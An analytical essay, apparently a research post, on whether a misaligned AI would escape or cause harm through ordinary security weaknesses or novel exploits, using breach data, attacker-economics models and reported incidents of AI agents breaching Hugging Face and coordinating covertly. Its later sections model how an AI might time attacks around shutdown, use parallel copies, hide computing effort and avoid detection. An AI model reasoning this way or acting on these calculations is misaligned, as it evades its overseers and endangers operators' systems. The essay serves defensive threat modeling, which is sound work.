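# Would a Misaligned AI Use Ordinary Weaknesses or Novel Ones?

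## What counts as an ordinary or a novel failure path

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not approve. Its failure path is the sequence of steps that takes it from its intended role to a harmful result, such as deleting records its operators rely on or copying itself to computers outside their control. An ordinary path (many writers say "mundane") consists of known weaknesses of the kind human intruders often use, such as a leaked password, an account with more permissions than its work requires, a bug whose fix nobody installed, or an employee who trusted the wrong caller. A novel path relies on something defenders did not foresee.

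Anyone who gives an AI system access to real computers has to guess which kind of path it would take if its aims went wrong, because the guess determines where to put defensive effort. If a misaligned AI would use known gaps, then changing passwords, trimming permissions and installing repairs provides most of the available safety. If it would find a way around those fixes, the same work provides only a little. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason to fear the second case: when designers penalize one behavior, the system's next-best option may be the most similar behavior that the penalty does not cover. The entry concerns penalties inside an AI's own goals, but closing a security hole creates much the same situation, because it removes one route and leaves the aim intact.

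### Terms from computer security

A credential is a password, token or key that proves the right to use a system. It works for anyone who has it, including a thief. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's rules. An exploit is code or a technique that uses the flaw, and a patch is the maker's fix for it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone exploits it.

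An attack class is a family of weaknesses that share one cause. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside memory for incoming data but doesn't check that the data fits. The excess spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker who composes it carefully can make the computer run it as instructions. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) traces the technique to a 1972 planning study, which already described how a user could seize control of a machine this way. CISA and FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency) still describes the class as prevalent, although programming languages that manage memory safely prevent it. Each overflow is a separate flaw that needs its own patch, but a defender who understands the class knows roughly what the next one will look like.

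### Four grades of novelty

"Novel" can mean that nobody had spotted a particular bug, or that nobody had imagined the physical effect behind an attack. These are very different situations for a defender, and a four-grade scale distinguishes them.

| Grade | What defenders know beforehand | What they can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known flaw left open | The exact weakness | Fix it |
| 2. New flaw of a known class | The kind of weakness, but not this instance | Hunt for instances, or remove the whole class |
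| 3. New class | The part of the system concerned, but not this kind of weakness | Limit what any single failure exposes |
| 4. Unmodeled domain | Nothing relevant, because their picture of the system leaves the domain out | Very little on purpose |

Leaked credentials, excessive permissions and misplaced trust belong with the known flaws left open, even though no programmer made a mistake.

The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax shows how far an intruder can get through a known flaw. On March 8, a US government team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building web applications. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Equifax had circulated the warning to an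 out-of-date mailing list, so the people responsible for the patch never received it. The company's own scan a week later missed the flaw. In May, attackers began to extract data. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the three databases behind the portal into 48 unrelated ones. The attack lasted about 76 days and exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people.

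According to CISA and FBI's *#StopRansomware*, the extortion gang CL0P began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer on May 27, 2023. Organizations use the product to exchange files, and the gang stole data from the databases underneath. Because the flaw was unknown, installing patches promptly would not have helped the victims. It was an SQL injection flaw, which means the software passed a visitor's text to its database in a way that made the database execute part of the text as a command. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on SQL injection cites two decades of documentation and effective remedies, and notes that others had considered such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007. So this was a new flaw of a known class, and the maker had every opportunity to know about the class even if it did not know about this flaw.

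Spectre is an example of a new class. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), by Paul Kocher and colleagues, showed how to cause wrong guesses that make the processor briefly handle secret data it should never have touched. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but its fast local memory keeps a trace, and an attacker can recover the secret by timing which items now load quickly. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google, explains that earlier timing attacks observed only computations that a program legitimately performed. Engineers could therefore harden the few programs that handled sensitive material, but Spectre put any data in memory at risk. The paper says that "top minds" had overlooked these design flaws for decades. The team found no comprehensive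 remedy in software and moved the Chrome browser to a different security design.

Spectre is near the upper border of its grade. Researchers had demonstrated timing attacks since 1996, so defenders already had a parent category for it. But Mcilroy and colleagues stress that such leaks lie outside the formal models programmers use to prove their software safe. A chip designer could reasonably call Spectre a new class, while a language designer could call it a route through an unmodeled domain.

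A cipher machine from the Second World War makes the case for the top grade clearer. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, describes how Bell Telephone sold the military a machine for enciphering teletype messages and assured it that the machine was secure. During a test in a Bell laboratory, a researcher noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room spiked each time the machine stepped. He could read the message in plain text from the spikes. Nobody had broken the cipher, and a better one would not have helped, because the message leaked through radio signals that the machine gave off, and the defenders had modeled only the machine's mathematics.

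A failure path's grade can change over time. Once the agencies had a name for these emissions, and shields and filters against them, a leak from another machine was a new flaw of a known class.

### Novel combinations

Some failure paths surprise defenders even though no single step would. In *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, the journalist Mat Honan (2012) describes how, in about an hour, intruders took over and deleted his Google account, posted racist messages from his Twitter account, and used his Apple ID to erase his phone, tablet and laptop. According to Scientific American's *How the iCloud Hack Happened and How to Avoid Being Next*, Amazon's support staff let the intruders see four digits of his credit card, which Amazon treated as harmless, and Apple's support staff accepted the same four digits as proof of identity. Each rule looks tolerable alone. The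 weakness existed only in the combination, which neither company was likely to examine.

A path is a novel combination if each step is familiar but nobody foresaw the combination. This is a yes-or-no label, recorded separately from the four grades. Equifax's attackers also combined two weaknesses, an unpatched server and stored passwords, but that combination was not novel, because GAO describes moving from one compromised machine to its neighbors as a usual technique.

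Since most paths have several steps, it is safer to classify each step as ordinary or novel than to classify the whole path. An AI might leave its sandbox through a new kind of flaw and then need a leaked credential to reach anything of value. Whether an observer calls this path novel or ordinary will depend on which step they look at. The ordinary step may matter more to the defender, because revoking the credential blocks the whole path unless the AI has a substitute.

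### How "zero-day" confuses the argument

The MOVEit flaw was a zero-day, and people who agree on the facts about it can still disagree about whether to call it novel or ordinary. It can be called novel because nobody had reported that particular flaw, or ordinary because it was of a type that security professionals already knew well.

Common definitions of a zero-day make it easy to confuse a new flaw with a new kind of flaw. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, says a *zero day attack* exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. Neither definition mentions the kind of flaw. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) covers the 58 zero-days that researchers detected and disclosed that year,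 of which only two stood out as novel. Memory corruption, the broad family that includes buffer overflows, accounted for 39 of the 58. Even one of the two exceptions exploited a classic arithmetic error, though the skill of the exploit impressed the analysts. The other escaped a sandbox through logic errors alone, which they had rarely seen. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days, about 35% of them memory-safety flaws, and found that SQL injection was still common in web-facing business products.

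These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. Unfamiliar kinds of attack are presumably harder to notice, so the counts are weak evidence that new classes are rare. They do give good evidence that one can infer almost nothing about a flaw's class from the word "zero-day". A report that an AI model has found zero-days therefore does not show whether it found anything above the second grade.

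The line between known and new flaws is also blurry. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* classifies 17 of the 41 zero-days of 2022 as variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. In one case that Stone describes, Microsoft's patch for a Windows flaw was incomplete, and attackers found another way to reach the same weakness. This could count as a known flaw left open or as a new flaw of a known class, and the choice matters little as long as everyone says which they mean.

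### Available, chosen and successful paths

People who argue about what a misaligned AI "would do" often don't distinguish between whether a failure path is available, whether the AI chooses it, and whether it succeeds. A path is available if the weakness exists and the AI can find and reach it. The AI chooses the path if it starts to follow it, given its aims and its view of the alternatives. The path succeeds if it leads to the harmful result before anyone intervenes.

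The history of the Bell cipher machine shows that a failure path can be available long before anyone knows whether an adversary could succeed with it or has chosen it. The radio leak was available as soon as the military switched the machine on. Officers of the Army's Signal Corps doubted that a spy could exploit such faint signals in the field, and reportedly told Bell to prove it. Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center in New York and recorded for about an hour. Within another three or four hours, they had about 75% of the text. It was hardest to establish whether an adversary had chosen the path. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna at a hospital across the street from his own cipher center, but it was gone when he checked the next day.

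For any single path, the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(available) × P(chosen, if available) × P(successful, if chosen)

Closing a weakness reduces that path's availability to zero, but it may also make the system more likely to choose another path, so the total risk can fall by less than the closed path contributed. A security audit of a network gives evidence about which paths are available, and experiments that leave an AI several ways to misbehave give evidence about which it chooses. Breach records are hard to use as evidence about any one term because they describe paths that somebody chose, that worked, and that an investigator later reconstructed.

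### The two positions

The ordinary position is that a misaligned AI would use known weaknesses because they are plentiful and they work. GAO observes that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack, and that attackers use custom-built ones when a target's defenses justify them. Stone expects attackers to need new classes of bug only once the familiar ones have become hard to exploit. An AI agent's operators have also already given it credentials, permissions and some trust, which a human intruder has to steal, so it would have little reason to invent new attacks. On this view, fixing known weaknesses would provide most of the available safety, and novel attacks would become the main worry only after defenders had finished that work.

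People who expect novel failure paths think human attackers are a poor guide to what a capable AI would do, because it would search many more options than people do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that on rich problems, where more computing power keeps turning up better solutions, an advanced agent will consider possibilities that no human thought of, which it calls cognitive uncontainability. One example is a program that manipulates its computer's memory so that the hardware gives off a cellphone signal, doing deliberately what the Bell machine did by accident. Fixing every known weakness would leave that route open. Arbital also holds that an AI at least as competent as human civilization could use any tactic a human can think of, so the ordinary paths remain available. The disagreement is about which path the AI would choose, and on the novel view the best one it could find,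 and so the one it would take, would often be one that nobody had prepared for.

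## Starting from what human attackers do

Too few AI systems have pursued harmful aims of their own for us to know how often they would use ordinary or novel weaknesses. But human intruders are behind thousands of recorded cases a year. We can use these cases to estimate a base rate, the share of past intrusions that used each kind of weakness, and then adjust it for the ways an AI differs from a human criminal.

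### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. Almost a hundred organizations contributed data, including forensic investigators, insurers and law enforcement agencies. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it. The table shows the earliest step that investigators could establish.

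| First known step | 2026 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 31% | 20% |
| Phishing (a deceptive message, sent in the hope that someone acts on it) | 16% | 16% |
| Abusing credentials | 13% | 22% |
| Pretexting (a live conversation under a false identity, such as a call to a help desk) | 6% | Not on the list |

The reported share of credential abuse fell nine percentage points, partly because Verizon added pretexting to its list of first steps this year. Pretexting and credential abuse often overlap, as when a caller persuades a help desk to reset a password and then logs in with it. Without the change, credential abuse would have stood at 16%, so relabeling explains about three of the nine points but not the other six.

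The table also understates how often attackers abuse credentials, because it counts only first steps. At any stage of the breach, credential abuse appears in 39% of cases, more than any other entry method that Verizon tracks. Verizon also looked at how intruders with an ordinary account obtain an administrator's powers. In a subset of incidents with enough detail, 9% involved exploiting a software flaw for this purpose, while 20% involved copying credentials out of a Windows computer's memory. Verizon found that tighter permissions help against about 65% of the techniques listed for this stage in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do, while patches help against only about 10%.

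On the four-grade scale, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse all count as known weaknesses. The 31% is harder to place because it includes both old flaws that nobody patched and new flaws of known classes, and Verizon doesn't separate them. Its review of the year cites an analysis that found attackers used 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities before their public disclosure. But that figure is a share of flaws rather than breaches, and one flaw can lead to one breach or hundreds.

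These percentages leave out breaches that began with an error or with an insider's misuse of access. That omission matters because an AI agent with an account on its operator's systems resembles an insider more than an outside attacker. Misuse of privileges makes up only about 3% of all breaches, but that probably reflects how few employees want to attack their employer. It is little evidence of which path an insider would take if they did want to.

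### Old flaws that still work

CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which are the ones an organization has most reason to fix. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that in 2025 they fully fixed 26% of the cataloged flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. They left another 16% entirely unfixed. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

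Part of the reason is that the median organization had 16 of these flaws to deal with, up from 11. There also seems to be a limit on how fast organizations can patch. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of instances were still open a week after detection, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* attributes the rise in exploitation to slow and incomplete patching, and reports that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

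Attackers have little need for new flaws in these conditions. Verizon found signs that 991 of the flaws in the catalog had been exploited in the previous 12 months. Attackers targeted almost half of these nearly every day, and four-fifths of that group had been in the public vulnerability register since before 2024. The causes were familiar too, with 89% of organizations having to patch memory-safety flaws such as buffer overflows.

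Weak passwords and excessive permissions last even longer. In the cloud accounts of outside suppliers, resolving half of these problems took almost eight months. Instead of looking for them, an attacker can buy access from a broker, typically for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. An attacker considering a new exploit would have to weigh its cost against those prices.

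### What attackers use AI for

If novel attacks were rare only because they take much skilled labor, attackers with AI assistance should have started using more of them. Verizon tested something close to this with data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic used the MITRE catalog of techniques to classify the activity of 793 malicious users it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

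Verizon then measured how common each technique was by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that used it. The median count was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Among techniques for getting into a system, phishing accounted for 44% and exploiting vulnerabilities for 32%.

This is good evidence that these people mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. It is much weaker evidence about novelty, because "rare" here means an uncommon entry in a catalog of known techniques, and a new class of attack would have had no entry to match. Verizon states this limitation explicitly and adds that the more inventive users stood out by how they chained stages together, or by letting an AI agent choose targets, which sounds more like a novel combination than a new class.

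The sample also included only users Anthropic had caught, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks. Anthropic's own longer analysis, of 832 accounts up to March 2026, found AI use in all 14 of the catalog's broad stages of attack and in 482 of its finer subdivisions. In most of these cases a person presumably set the goal, so the data are better evidence of what human criminals want from AI than of what an AI would choose for itself. They also end before the more recent advances in AI's ability to find software flaws.

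### Why attackers keep their old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, propose an economic explanation for why attackers exploit so few known vulnerabilities. Earlier research had found attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, although much security advice assumes an attacker will eventually exploit any flaw within reach. In the model, attackers can build new exploits but put off the work as long as the old ones pay well enough.

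Suppose there are N machines, and the attacker's current exploit works on a fraction θ of them. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so the number still exposed after time t is

N·θ·e^(−λt)

Allodi and colleagues cite a finding that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If patching that many takes 180 days, then under this formula half of the vulnerable systems are still exposed after about 54 days and a quarter after about 108.

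Each exposed machine is worth revenue r to the attacker. Continuing to use an old exploit costs almost nothing, because software can disguise it from antivirus programs in minutes. An exploit for another flaw has a large upfront cost, C. The attacker prefers money now to money later, so the model multiplies profit at time t by e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate.

If the attacker adds a new exploit at time T, revenue from then on is

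r·N·[θ·e^(−λt) + Δθ·e^(−λ(t−T))]

Here Δθ is the fraction of machines that only the new exploit can reach. The new pool excludes machines that were vulnerable to the old exploit, even if the new exploit works on them too. The old pool keeps shrinking, while the new pool starts to shrink only at T.

The attacker chooses T to get the most discounted profit. Building the exploit early brings in the new machines sooner, but building it late postpones the cost. For the next exploit, Allodi and colleagues arrive at a delay of

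T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − (δ/(λ+δ))·Δθ·N]

The term C/r is the number of machines whose revenue would cover the cost of the exploit, and the term after the minus sign grows with the number of machines the exploit would newly open. The attacker therefore waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less time if each machine brings in more revenue or the exploit opens more new machines. If the bracket equals 1, its logarithm is zero, so there is no delay. As C shrinks toward zero relative to revenue, the model turns into the traditional one, in which the attacker can deploy any exploit at any time. The cost of writing exploits is therefore one of the main things to reconsider for an AI. The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than any particular number of days, since an outsider can't observe C, r or δ.

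The model makes three predictions about mass attackers:

- They will use only one exploit per software version, because a second flaw in the same version exposes the same machines and Δθ is zero.
- They will mostly pick flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, because these have a low C.
- They will be slow to adopt new exploits, with gaps of more than 100 days.

To test the predictions, Allodi and colleagues used up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They couldn't observe when anyone built an exploit, so they took pairs of attacks on the same machine and measured the time between them. The resulting dataset has about 2.3 million rows describing such pairs. (The paper's subtitle speaks of two million attack signatures, but the number of distinct signatures was 1,573.)

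Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind of pair for every type of software. Pairs that used two different flaws in one software version were predicted to be the rarest, and they were for browser plug-ins. For servers, they were about as common as pairs that involved two different versions. The prediction failed for Internet Explorer only because of one pair of flaws in version 7. The attack code for one flaw was a rearrangement of the code for the other with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. This is only one case, but it suggests that attackers will use a redundant exploit when making it takes very little effort.

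The data supported the third prediction. For about 800 days after an attack, a machine's next attack was more likely to exploit the same flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version from 2015, Allodi and Massacci likewise estimated that attackers use an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

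However, the standard regressions explain at most 13% of the variation in how many machines suffered an attack, and most of that comes from characteristics of the victims, such as their location. The model's own variables explain less than 2%. Their effects mostly have the predicted signs, but with over two million rows even a tiny effect is statistically significant.

The same pattern could also arise because the few people who can write reliable exploits are already busy, or because the other components of an attack are hard to buy. Allodi and colleagues doubt the first explanation because underground markets have many competing sellers, but they can't rule out either one. The data show that mass attackers reuse old exploits for years, but it is less clear how much of this is due to reluctance and how much to inability.

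A more serious limit here is that the model covers only mass attackers, who want many machines and don't care which. If one machine is patched, they move on to another. A dedicated attacker wants something from a particular network and may have no substitute for it. Allodi and Massacci left out dedicated attackers because nobody can predict their motives and targets, and because there is little data to check a model against. An AI that wanted something from the organization running it would usually be a dedicated attacker.

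### State intelligence services as a comparison

The closest human comparison is a state intelligence service, which picks particular targets, can wait, and usually wants information more than money. North Korea is an exception, since its hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency, according to Verizon's review of 2025. State-affiliated groups appear in close to 15% of the breaches for which Verizon could identify the type of outside attacker.

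If patience and resources lead attackers toward novelty, state attackers should use more zero-days, and to some extent they do. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and could attribute 42 of the 90. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 15 of the 42 definitely or probably belonged to state espionage groups and 18 to commercial spyware vendors. States therefore account for about 36% of the attributed zero-days, more than twice their share of breaches. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* counts only firm attributions, with 12 for states, seven of them for China, and 15 for spyware vendors. These vendors typically sell to governments, so the share of zero-days that ultimately serves states may be much larger.

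These shares are rough, because 48 of the 90 zero-days have no attribution and the breach data come from a different sample. But a difference this large probably means that states use new flaws more readily than criminals do. States are also better organized to find them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that Chinese groups draw on a system for developing zero-days that spans industry, universities and government. In the work-averse model, an institution like that has already paid much of C and can spread the cost over many operations.

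The same services also regularly use ordinary methods. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involve social engineering, often over a long period. An attacker may pose as a recruiter, build a relationship with an employee, and then ask for help with code that contains malware. Espionage was also the motive in 23% of what Verizon calls basic web application attacks, which mostly use stolen credentials and unpatched flaws.

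Some state operatives apply for jobs instead of breaking in. Amazon blocked more than 1,800 attempts by North Koreans to get hired as remote workers, which it recognized by a characteristic 110-millisecond delay in their typing. An applicant who is hired receives credentials and permissions from the employer, much as an AI agent does.

In another 2025 case, a state group gained long-term access to the development systems of F5, which makes networking equipment, and took source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed. The group therefore learned of new flaws without having to find them itself.

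So attackers with patience and money seem to shift partly from known flaws to new flaws of known classes, but they still use passwords, persuasion and old bugs wherever those work. The counts don't show states regularly using new classes of attack, though they might not show this even if it were happening.

### Attacks missing from the data

A breach enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, and the case reaches one of the contributors. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to the report, warns readers not to treat its percentages as an organization's chance of suffering an attack. The percentages also shouldn't be read as frequencies among all attacks, detected or not.

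The filter can skew the data a lot. Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches, and ransomware gangs have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data because it is so well documented. An intelligence service has strong reason to stay hidden, and so would a misaligned AI that expected its operators to shut it down if they found out.

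Verizon's procedures also make it harder for an unfamiliar attack to show up. Verizon counts a case only if it involves at least one recognized category of action, and it leaves details that investigators mark as unknown out of the relevant percentages. If nobody can work out how an intruder got in, the case is excluded from the calculation and doesn't reduce the 31% for exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon's analysts also assume that a unique finding is more likely to be a data problem than a discovery. That is sensible for most purposes, but a new class of attack would look like a unique finding at first.

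There is some evidence that the missing attacks may be the novel ones. State groups favor devices at the edge of a network, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that these often lack the detection software that ordinary computers run. A new exploit on such a device could go unnoticed for a long time.

But ordinary attacks can be very hard to see too. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee. Verizon reports that attackers are replacing recognizable hacking tools with the remote-access software that administrators use, which the organization has often already approved. In one common scheme, an attacker claiming to be from the help desk messages an employee on Microsoft Teams and persuades them to share access to their desktop. The attack then runs through approved tools, with no malicious code to detect. So some of the missing attacks are probably even more mundane than the recorded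 ones. Verizon's appendices establish that attacks are missing, but not which kind is missing more often.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the share of recorded attacks that are novel, and suppose that an ordinary attack is k times as likely to enter the record as a novel one. The true share of novel attacks is then

k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

Google's review of 2021 found that two of 58 zero-days were novel, or about 3.4%. If ordinary attacks are ten times as likely to be detected as novel ones, the true share is about 26%. It reaches half only if they are 28 times as likely. But novelty is more likely among zero-days than among attacks in general, and most breaches don't need a zero-day. If one recorded attack in 200 were novel, the same tenfold difference in detection would give a true share of about 5%.

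Nobody has measured k well, because that would require counting undetected attacks. If stolen passwords are easier to miss than novel exploits, k is below 1 and the correction goes the other way. The base rate is therefore decent evidence that ordinary paths are common among human attackers, including patient ones, but much weaker evidence of exactly how rare novel ones are.

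## Correcting for patience, parallel copies, search and motive

The work-averse model explains human attackers' habits by the effort that attacks take. An AI could need a different amount of effort and have different aims, so the human base rate needs some correction. The correction is easier to check if we say which quantity each difference between an AI and a person changes.

### A simple choice rule

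Suppose an AI gives every path it can find a worth, W:

W = p·V − C − d·L

Here p is the chance that the path succeeds, V is the value of the goal, C is the cost of preparing and following the path, d is the chance that someone detects the attempt, and L is the loss if they do. The AI picks the path with the highest W. If the highest W is negative, the AI does nothing harmful.

These are all the AI's own estimates. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise treats a bid for power as rational only if the AI sees a realistic chance of success. An AI that overrates its chances may therefore try a path that its operators consider hopeless. The risk that detection stops an attempt already lowers p, so L should include only what the AI loses beyond that attempt, such as later chances to try again.

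The rule also assumes that the AI cares only about average outcomes. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. An AI like that would favor well-tested paths more than W suggests. Other AIs may not weigh their options this carefully. In the replies to *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader expected some early systems to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Another expected any system with a real chance of taking over to behave fairly rationally. The rule is probably a better guide to very capable systems than to weak ones.

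### Patience

Unlike a criminal gang, an AI may not need income. If time adds little to C, the AI can search for a new flaw for a long time, which raises p for novel paths.

But patience also helps an AI use ordinary weaknesses, because it can wait for someone to make a mistake instead of inventing a new attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody leaves a usable password or permission within the AI's reach. Over two years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 71%.

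Patience also affects when an attacker uses an exploit. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who already has one and doesn't know when the best opportunity will come. Persistence is the chance that an unused exploit still works in the next period, and stealth is the chance that a used one does. In the paper's main example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff now, and using the exploit halves its chance of lasting another year. If persistence is 10%, the attacker should use the exploit even on a roll of 1. If persistence is 100%, it should wait for a roll of at least 4.

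Waiting is generally better when persistence is high, stealth is low and the largest stakes are rare. Criminals who profit from stolen card numbers face much the same stakes every day, so in the model they should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. An AI with one large goal is closer to the case where waiting is better. If it had a novel exploit, it might leave it unused for a long time, and no incident record would show that the exploit existed.

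But persistence is probably falling. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. AI makes rediscovery much easier. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, cheap models the code containing 95 flaws that an AI system from the security company AISLE had found. The best model rediscovered 65 of them in four passes. Being given the right files is a big advantage over a real search. Still, if one AI can find a flaw, a defender's AI may soon find it too, which weakens the case for saving it.

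The AI itself may not last either, because developers retrain and replace their models. This acts like a discount rate on the AI's plans. If its chance of surviving with its aims intact halves every six months, a plan that takes t months keeps a fraction 2^(−t/6) of its value, so a one-month plan keeps 89% and a two-year plan about 6%. In the example above, the chance that a usable mistake turns up within two years is 71%, but the chance that it turns up while the AI is still there to use it is 28%. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12% of its current level, for instance from 20% to above 22.4%.

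*Can the AI afford to wait?* centers on this trade-off. Training might overwrite the AI's goal, or the developers might abandon the model for unrelated reasons, so the AI has to weigh "goal decay" against its improving odds of success and may act before it is ready. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that an agent that discounts the future by only about 1% per step, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, has a strong incentive to eliminate the threat of shutdown. Caring about the distant future can therefore make an AI hurry. An AI in a hurry will usually exploit an ordinary weakness, because a known weakness doesn't require a long search.

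The six-month figure is only an illustration. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version dated February 2025, retired in February 2026, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lasted about 16 months. Anthropic announced these retirements two to four months ahead. An AI that knew its retirement date would face a deadline instead of steady decay, and it would lose little by waiting until shortly before that date, as long as nobody retrained it before then. An AI might also discount the future less if it expected its successor to share its aims, or if it expected someone to run it again, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models.

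A single run is much shorter than the time a model stays in use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that every agent it identified as a central coordinator had ended its run by the morning after the attack escalated. An AI that plans beyond one run needs somewhere to leave instructions for the next, and operators can look for those instructions.

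### Parallel copies

In the same incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board. They did not all run on the same model, but their number gives a realistic scale for a calculation. Suppose each of n = 1,200 copies searches for a new flaw, and each has a chance q = 0.1% of finding one that works. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

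1 − (1 − q)^n = 1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

Copies also save time. If the work divides evenly, 1,200 copies can finish a search in less than 15 hours that would take one copy two years. This removes most of the discount for replacement, but only for work that can be split up. Extra copies can't make an employee's next mistake come sooner, so they raise p more for novel paths than for ordinary ones. Of the four differences, this is probably the strongest reason to expect novelty.

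The 70% is an upper bound, though, because copies of one model share the same training and most of the same blind spots. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the real figure is lower whenever the success rate varies from problem to problem. They also analyzed 256 attempts by one small model at each of 500 mathematics problems, in five separate sessions. Attempts at any given problem were almost independent, but some problems were far easier for the model than others, so someone who doesn't know how hard their problem is for the model can't simply use the average rate.

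The same applies to searches for a flaw. We may believe that q averages 0.1% without knowing whether the target contains any flaw this model can find. The average is 0.1% in every row of the table.

| What we believe about q | Chance that at least one of 1,200 copies succeeds |
|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1% | 70% |
| Equally likely to be 0.2% or zero | 45% |
| 10% likely to be 1%, otherwise zero | 10% |

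In the last row, the correlation between any two searches is still below 0.01, so a test on a few copies would be unlikely to detect it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same inequality for repeated runs of AI agents and lists other conditions that runs may share without anyone noticing, such as a prompt template or cache state.

Experiments with software flaws show the same effect. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. It reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. If every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent, the two runs together would have reproduced about 79 different flaws, but they reproduced only 63. A third run at the remaining 37 added one more, and further runs added none.

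An AI can reduce the overlap by mixing models. In HoF-Bench, four passes by the strongest model found 65 flaws, while one pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. All forty passes by the ten models, with an extra security briefing on the code, found 84. Every model missed the other 11, although another AI system had found them. Simecek and colleagues note that nine of these 11 were in programs written in C, so the models' shared blind spots are concentrated in particular places.

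Dividing the work also helps. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, ran Anthropic's model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They told each copy to concentrate on a different file so that the copies wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a way to crash machines remotely that people had missed for 27 years. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that had made itself a coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and gave other agents hundreds of assignments.

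These searches are cheap compared with a team of specialists, which lowers C for novel paths. But $20,000 is about 15 times the typical price of stolen administrator access, and many AI agents already have some access for free. A misaligned AI would also have to hide the computing time. If it could divert only 1% of its copies' effort, 1,200 copies would do the work of 12, and the 70% would fall to about 1.2% in the same period.

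The same formula gives the chance of detection. If each of 1,200 searches has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is again 70%. The AI can avoid much of this risk by searching a private copy of the target's software, as Carlini and colleagues did, but not if it has to probe the live system.

### How broadly an AI searches

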